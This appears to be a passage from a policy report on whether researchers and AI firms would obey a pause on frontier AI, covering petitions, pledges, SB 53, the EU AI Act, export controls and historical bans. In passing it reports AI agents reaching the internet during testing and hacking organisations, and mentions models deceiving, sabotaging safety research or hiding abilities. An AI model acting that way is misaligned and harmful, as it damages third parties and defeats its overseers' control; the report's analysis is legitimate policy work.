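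She might instead think AI is dangerous and that it would be safer in her hands. In ordinary competition, this can be a reason to stay in her job, since a less careful person might replace her. A pause weakens the argument, because nobody could lawfully take over her restricted research. To justify carrying on, she would have to believe that someone else was doing so in secret or abroad. A government recruiting for its own project could encourage that belief and might find plenty of volunteers. One reader of *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay on what staff might do if their company paused, points out that tens of thousands of people worked eagerly on nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite knowing the danger.

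Others may think that superintelligence will arrive whatever they do. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed superintelligence would arrive without him. This may well be true for one researcher among tens of thousands, but it isn't much of a reason to do the work. If the same system would arrive on the same day without her, she deserves neither credit for its benefits nor blame for its harms. She mainly gains her pay and the enjoyment of the work. A pause that people expect to hold would undermine this excuse, though news of a single successful covert project could revive it.

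### When staff can leave together

Employees can affect a firm's decision without breaking any law. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse for a competitor. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* predicts a similar revolt if a company suddenly paused its frontier work.

A voluntary pause would most affect the people who build frontier models. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they can rally the rest of the workforce. They also know things that would help a rival. If many of them left for a company that hadn't paused, their old company would fall behind and the rival would speed up. A firm that foresaw this would be reluctant to pause. The departures could also defeat the purpose of the pause by helping more companies reach dangerous capabilities.

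The revolt may be less likely than the essay suggests. The essay's author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how the laboratories govern themselves, and one reader replies that software companies often reorganise much of their staff. People who maintain servers or clean data could do much the same work as before, and relatively few researchers would need new projects. Employers could also plan ahead, for example by offering paid leave or buying back shares.

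A law that bound every employer in the country would weaken researchers' bargaining position. A researcher could still move from Anthropic to OpenAI, but OpenAI couldn't lawfully give her restricted research either. Anthropic would no longer need to worry about losing its best researchers to a domestic rival by complying. With less competition for their skills, it might even cut their pay, which would make foreign offers more attractive.

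Employees would still have some leverage. They could leave together for a country without a pause or for an exempt government project. They could also start a company that stayed under the compute threshold, if the law let them work on algorithms. Or they could stay and join investors in lobbying against the pause, since both groups would have lost money on the same shares.

The threat of researchers leaving could also discourage firms from breaking the law. A firm planning to continue in secret or in open defiance would need the cooperation of the same scarce researchers, and some might resign rather than risk prison. A mandatory pause would therefore give managers who want to continue a reason to worry about losing staff, as well as those who want to stop.

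### What researchers have signed

There appear to be many such people. The signatories of the July petition included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. The petition gathered more than 1,200 signatures within about a day and later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

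Support varied a lot between companies. By the evening of publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the petition, according to the count Mowshowitz quotes. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, since they include other staff and cover only the first day. Not signing doesn't show opposition either, because people may not have seen the petition or may have wanted to stay out of public arguments.

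Signing the petition was less risky than it might seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reports. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 first-day signatories, almost a quarter, signed anonymously, according to GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A pause law would divide these two much more than the petition did.

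A 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences included people outside the leading companies. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Concern about misuse was more common. The LessWrong proposal cites the same survey as finding that 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-enabled bioweapons, and 86% about AI-enabled disinformation. These answers don't show how many researchers would give up their work because of such concerns.

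*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading laboratory do the same. They could take a sabbatical, walk out, or keep coming to work but work only on safety. A website would verify where they worked and keep their names secret until the condition was met. Until then, it would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory without naming the laboratories.

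The pledge is a way to solve the assurance game between individuals. A researcher who is willing to stop only if others do can sign without the risk of stopping alone. It would also be more informative than a petition, because signatories would be promising to do something that could make them lose their jobs. But the author has only proposed the pledge and asked for feedback. Nobody has collected any signatures, and N and K are still blank.

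The requirement for N people at every laboratory could also let one company block the pledge. The proposed list includes xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the petition, which asked much less of its signatories than the pledge would. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. Leaving these companies out would make the pledge easier to trigger, but researchers who stopped would have less assurance that their rivals had stopped too.

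A statute would partly replace the pledge, because a worried researcher wouldn't have to wait for N colleagues at seven companies before refusing to do restricted research. She could point to the law if her manager objected. She might still fear losing her job, but refusing would no longer mean breaking the rules.

### From signature to conduct

People who sign statements about slowing down often keep working at full speed. Kahn (2023) reported that the early signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause included Elon Musk and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Musk's own company, xAI, has since joined the race to develop AI. The letter asked every laboratory to stop and none did, so this isn't quite hypocrisy. But it shows how little a signature commits someone to when the pause depends on others stopping and they don't.

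In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signatory, said he used to wish that big training improvements were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder, though he is presumably still looking for them.

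Company statements haven't been a much better guide. Amodei signed the petition in July, but Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as ruling out pacing the frontier alone. The company still announced its six-week delay at the end of November.

For these people, continuing to work while everyone else does is legal, well paid and easy to justify, but continuing after a ban would mean risking a criminal record, probably in secret and without most of their colleagues. The petition is therefore better evidence that its signatories would accept a coordinated slowdown than that they would start one. People who didn't sign wouldn't necessarily break the law either. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to be law-abiding and gainfully employed.

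Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, a field of 20,000 would shrink to between 200 and 2,000. Even the lower figure is larger than the group Luan would trust to build a frontier model. But those who carried on would probably be scattered and short of chips, and few would be from that group unless a government or a well-funded covert project recruited them.

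## How well do AI firms obey the rules they already have?

AI firms operate under voluntary pledges, disclosure laws, European regulation and export controls. Most of these rules are less than four years old, and none of the cases described here has yet ended in a penalty for a frontier developer.

### Voluntary pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking compliance.

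*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

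Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%. Weight security would matter a great deal in a pause, because a covert project that stole a frontier model could skip most of the work of building one.

But a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. The scores could also be too generous, because they rest entirely on what companies wrote about themselves and so measure disclosure more reliably than conduct.

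A company can also withdraw a pledge. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it openly dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and no regulator could object. Nine months later the company delayed its next model anyway. The promise was therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's behavior, both while it was in force and afterwards.

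The newest pledge is a one-page accord that Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The companies promised "robust internal controls" against hacking and cooperation with outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it specifies no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the law would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates answer that the law applies only after the damage is done. After two months, it is too early to judge whether the six companies are complying, and the accord gives outsiders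 little information for judging that.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they will prevent incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must follow the framework and not mislead anyone about their compliance. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

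As enacted, SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. At its current rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in that much roughly every ten minutes. The law also leaves each company to write and revise its own framework.

The first public accusation, against OpenAI, came within weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

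OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on proxies and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

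The critics seem to have the better case on procedure, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when the model was ready to ship, and then judged whether the model met it. A framework doesn't constrain a company much if the company can reinterpret it on release day. Whether the model was dangerous is a separate question, which topping a benchmark doesn't settle. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

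California acted more forcefully after the July hacks by OpenAI's agents, whose victims included Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance law long predates SB 53 and isn't subject to its $1 million limit. So a firm that looks only at the maximum fine in an AI statute may underestimate what a determined prosecutor can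 do to it.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the hack, but it was also under investigation by then, which gave it a reason to look cooperative.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy commits it to watch for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress meets this description if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more chips or other inputs.

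Anthropic wrote in the public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a less certain private version. In that version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

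In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed.

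This was an understatement rather than a false figure, and the true figure is hard to determine. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One benchmark index gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on an assumption about how hard the tasks were. Anthropic could have believed in good faith that it was below two. Still, it told the public less about its doubts than it told METR, and its public account made it look safely under its own limit.

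METR could find this out only because Anthropic gave it access. From August 12 to October 29 the company provided internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, though it could refuse any request. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A firm under a pause would have the same commercial reason for secrecy, and a legal one too if the evidence was incriminating.

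Outside review has made a difference, though. METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and METR (2026) expected the company to publish a corrected version. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic itself admitted in the August report that a classifier, a program that screens for misuse, had a gap for eleven months that the company had not noticed earlier. Some breaches of a pause would presumably be similar oversights, which a firm couldn't report until it noticed them.

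The argument over a factor of two would probably come up again under the precursor clause of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which covers systems that greatly accelerate AI research. METR's staff had unusually good access for eleven weeks and still could not say whether the speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3. A developer accused of owning such a system could dispute the measurement for a long time, but would have much less room to dispute the number of operations in a training run.

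### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to be transparent and to reduce risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation but only 0.12% of the company's latest valuation.

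Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's inquiry into the summer's hacking incidents as the first test of these powers. The companies, rather than regulators, revealed the incidents. OpenAI disclosed its own in July, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had hit anyone based in the EU. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

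Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Commission might still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act requires such assessments. The companies may therefore have broken no European rule.

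A pause law, by contrast, would have to apply mainly to research. It would also need faster enforcement. Nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal case. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the American bill's compute threshold in just over three weeks. A regulator that took five months to begin would be investigating a finished model, whose weights the firm might already have copied. Investigators will probably get quicker with practice, and a training run plainly over a legal limit should need less legal analysis than an escaped agent.

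### Chip export controls

Export controls are the only rules in this section that have put people at serious risk of prison. American law allows up to 20 years for wilful violations. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, though the government has changed the details several times. The controls apply mainly to people who sell and ship chips, not to the developers who train models on them.

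Nvidia first responded to American limits on chip exports by lawfully designing around them. It made the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, to fall just under the limits, and sold them to Chinese customers. The government extended the limits to cover both chips in October 2023. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that made it famous. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold for a pause should expect developers to design their work to fall just under it.

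Other sellers broke the law. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for that three-week run past 10^25 operations if one developer had them all in one place. With 140,000 H100s, the run would take less than two days. But the smuggled chips were of several types and went to many buyers, so few of those buyers could have done this.

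Prosecutors have caught some of the people involved. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case about exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the think tank's central estimate for 2024. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the defendants had set out dummy servers to fool inspectors. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

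If that allegation is true, the machines an inspector counts in a data centre may be fake, and any that are missing may be running somewhere else.

The smuggling shows that the threat of prison doesn't stop a profitable trade when the chance of getting caught seems low, though we can't tell from it how many more chips would have reached China without the threat. Smugglers also have advantages that a frontier developer lacks. They can work in small groups through shell companies, sell the goods within weeks and close the business afterwards. A frontier developer is a publicly known company that has to keep thousands of chips running in one place for months.

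### From these rules to a pause

None of the rules in this record bans an AI developer's main business under threat of prison, so firms might obey a pause better or worse than they have obeyed these rules.

Firms might obey a pause better than they obey the present rules. The fines for breaching SB 53 are negligible for a large developer, and there is no fine for breaking a pledge. An executive might be relaxed about an ambiguous phrase in a safety framework but much more careful when a mistake could mean years in prison. A compute limit would also be harder to reinterpret than the frameworks companies write for themselves. How much difference larger penalties make is partly an economic question, and economists who study law enforcement have examined it in other industries.

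Firms might also obey a pause less well than they obey the present rules, which are easy to follow. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, whereas a pause would stop a developer from building its next model and perhaps weaken its investors' confidence. OpenAI's score of 83% on the White House commitments is therefore weak evidence of whether it would give up its next model.

The record is also incomplete because it depends largely on what firms disclose. The Midas Project built its complaint on OpenAI's own publications, European and Californian officials learned of the hacks after the companies disclosed them, and METR saw Anthropic's data by invitation. Current law often rewards this openness, or at least doesn't punish it much. Under a pause, disclosing a prohibited training run would mean confessing to a crime, so firms would disclose less. A drop in reported violations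 after the law took effect would therefore not prove that firms were complying.

No frontier developer in these cases secretly broke a clear prohibition. The developers interpreted vague rules in their own favour, revised commitments that had become inconvenient and were slow to admit uncertainty, while the outright evasion came from hardware sellers. This supports the earlier conclusion that lawful avoidance would tempt a large developer most. It is weaker evidence that such a firm would not run a covert project, because developers have had few clear prohibitions to break and nobody has been inspecting them for secret training runs.

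## What happened when other research and products were banned?

Scientists and manufacturers in other fields have faced clearer demands to stop than AI developers have. The five cases here range from a private request among physicists to a law under which people went to prison, and in four of them someone carried on despite the demand.

### Fission papers, 1939–40

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Europe for New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. Szilard wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his attempt from private papers and interviews.

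Szilard's plan restricted publication but not research, and nobody could punish a physicist who refused to follow it. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Most of the people Szilard and his friends approached agreed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!", but then agreed to follow the majority and asked a journal to hold his paper. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington also promised support.

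The plan still needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons. On April 7 Joliot cabled, "my opinion is to publish now". The same day his team submitted an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5).

Joliot believed in open science, but he also had practical reasons to publish. He expected other laboratories to publish anyway, and coming second could cost his team the money it needed to develop nuclear power. His team thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that private manuscripts could be kept from the Germans and Soviets. As far as they knew, the pact was the idea of just two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department.

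Joliot's fear of being overtaken was mostly mistaken. Only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding back its papers while it waited for his answer. But Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy, and Szilard had promised a cable that took weeks to arrive. A news release had also wrongly suggested that Americans had published the French result. In terms of the assurance game described earlier, Joliot defected because he thought his rivals were unlikely to comply. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

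The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, which began research programmes.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee withheld the sensitive ones, expecting to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it had stopped sensitive American fission papers from appearing, without government involvement. By then German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

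Secrecy may have mattered a great deal. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept his measurement secret. German scientists made the same measurement wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. But in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a step towards making plutonium because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission.

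AI researchers could make the same mistake with methods meant for permitted models. Any frontier developer would also recognize Joliot's worries about rivals and funding. The main difference is that AI firms already keep many of their methods secret. Breit could control fission results through a few journals because physicists wanted to publish, but a firm can use a new training method without publishing it. Stopping publication would slow the spread of AI methods, but the firm that discovered them could still use them.

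### Bird flu experiments, 2012–17

In 2011 the public learned that two laboratories had altered H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to this kind of work. The leaders of both laboratories, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, signed the announcement. They had also promoted the idea, along with the chair of a US government biosecurity board, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

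Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reports that the researchers planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. The temptation to continue was mostly scientific, since a laboratory that carried on could have published before the others. There is no public evidence that any signatory continued the research during the moratorium.

The halt held until the researchers who had declared it ended it. All 40 signed the letter to restart the work, Fouchier told WGBH (2013). The letter supported resuming only in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), and this left American-funded projects waiting. The halt did not settle the argument that had caused it. An editorial in Nature said that the question of risks and benefits was still not fully resolved, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu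 researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*.

In October 2014 the American government stopped new federal grants for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had such grants to stop voluntarily. Officials could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let roughly half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new review process for risky experiments.

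The best-known dispute over the scope of the gain-of-function funding pause involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that shared an NIH grant with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, NIH officials questioned the group's plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth replied that the pause didn't apply, because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. NIH accepted this, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Five years later, senators and health officials were still arguing in public about whether this had been gain-of-function research.

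A ban on AI systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research would lead to similar arguments, because officials would have to predict what an experiment will produce. AI developers would also have far more money to spend on lawyers than virology laboratories do.

The 2012 halt looks like the most encouraging precedent for an AI pause, but it was easy to comply with because there were few laboratories, their leaders had proposed the halt themselves, and they expected it to be short. A virologist who waited a year lost a year of papers but faced no pressure from investors. The funding pause is also a poor model for AI, because frontier developers pay for their own research.

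### Gene-edited babies, 2018

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first babies from gene-edited embryos. He had altered their DNA to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese health rules from 2003 forbade editing embryos for reproduction but set no criminal penalty.

He Jiankui's team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and implanted edited embryos. Two women gave birth to three children. The team forged an ethics certificate, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that He gave false information to the doctors who implanted the embryos, so they didn't know the embryos had been edited. His banned experiment therefore involved people who might well have refused to take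 part if they had understood it.

The court found that He Jiankui and his two colleagues had acted for "personal fame and gain". Fame seems to better explain why he announced the births himself, which set off an immediate investigation.

Some foreign scientists had known about the project earlier. In April 2018, He told Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, about a pregnancy. Mello objected and asked not to hear any more, but remained an adviser until after the news broke. Three scientists at Stanford University also knew something of He's plans. Stanford later cleared them of wrongdoing and found that they had raised concerns with He. None of these people is known to have told the Chinese authorities.

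In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague received two years and the other a suspended 18-month sentence. Because no criminal law dealt with embryo editing directly, the court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally. China later amended its criminal code to cover implanting edited embryos. He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research, though not to implanting embryos.

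He Jiankui's case is the closest of the five to that of an individual AI researcher who wants credit for being first. But He could expect a permanent place in the history of medicine if he confessed, while an AI researcher who finds a better training method might see others rediscover it within months.

### CFC-11 from eastern China, 2013–19

CFC-11 is a gas that destroys the ozone layer. Manufacturers used it to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, countries agreed to end nearly all production of such gases by 2010. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen at a predictable rate, but the decline slowed after 2012.

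*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern mainland China. It used frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and computer models of how winds carry the gas. The region emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

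The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already obtained evidence in 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were making foam with CFC-11. Traders told the group that most of the Chinese industry did the same. One company disguised itself with a sign calling it a "farming plant", according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. Laboratory tests later supported the companies' admissions that they used the gas.

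The companies said that CFC-11 made better foam and was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper than the legal alternative. On the 7,000 extra tonnes that escaped each year, that is a saving of only about $1 million. Some of the gas stays inside the foam, so the companies must have bought more than that, but even ten times as much would have saved them only about $10 million a year in total. They presumably broke the law for so little because they didn't expect anyone to stop them, and because a foam maker that paid for the legal chemical would have had to compete with rivals using CFC-11.

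Chinese authorities found and closed some of the illegal plants (The Conversation, 2019). By 2019, the region's annual CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level, to around 5,000 tonnes, no higher than before the violations began. The timing suggests enforcement worked, but emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall one or two years earlier, so some producers may have stopped before the case became an international scandal. Few individuals seem to have gone to prison, although one Chinese court jailed the head of a foam company for ten months.

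Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical, also continued despite a ban. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates them at about 7,600 tonnes a year, based on about 12,000 air samples. Some of these emissions may be legal, because factories may still use the chemical as a raw material.

The foam makers resemble people doing small-scale algorithmic research, since both are numerous, need little equipment and could easily pass as something else. But scientists in another country could measure the foam makers' gas in the air, and testing an algorithm on eight chips leaves no such trace. Closing a factory also stops its emissions, whereas copies of a model can still be used after the data centre that trained it is shut.

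### Volkswagen's diesel software, 2006–15

American law forbids carmakers to install a "defeat device", a part or program that switches off a car's pollution controls. For cars from 2007 onwards, regulators cut the legal limit on nitrogen oxides by more than 90%. This limit was hard for diesel engines to meet, because adjusting one to burn less fuel tends to increase these gases. IndustryWeek reports that Volkswagen tried and failed to design an engine that would meet it. The company then used software that recognised official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while they ran.

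*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that around half a million cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had Volkswagen's defeat-device software. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied mostly on emissions tests that carmakers ran themselves, and tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither set of tests revealed the problem, because the software was designed to make the cars pass.

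Researchers found Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident. In late 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, asked for bids to test American diesel cars on the road. It hoped to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University emissions centre that won the work. The centre tested three cars in the spring of 2013 with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, but similar cars passed in California's official laboratory, Fortune (2015) reported. A BMW diesel in the same study met its targets, so the limit was achievable.

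Volkswagen stalled for more than a year after the researchers reported their results, blaming a software fault and recalling cars. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators could withhold approval at no expense and without proving a crime. A government that licenses AI models could use the same kind of pressure.

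Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The company put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). That is about €2,700 for each car with the software, probably far more than the company saved by leaving out better equipment.

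Prison terms depended heavily on where people were. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months for his part in a "nearly 10-year conspiracy", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. Oliver Schmidt, a manager, got seven years and a $400,000 penalty. He said he learned of the software only in the summer of 2015, but he then helped to mislead regulators about it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. American police arrested Schmidt while he was on holiday in Miami, whereas five other indicted executives stayed in Germany.

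German courts have been much slower. In May 2025 a court sentenced one former manager to four and a half years and another to two years and seven months, and gave two others suspended sentences. Those verdicts are under appeal. Another trial, of six people, opened on November 24, 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Volkswagen also agreed to accept €4.1 million from Rupert Stadler, the former head of its Audi brand, for damage of about €300 million. Abendzeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) reports that a court has annulled the shareholders' approval of that deal.

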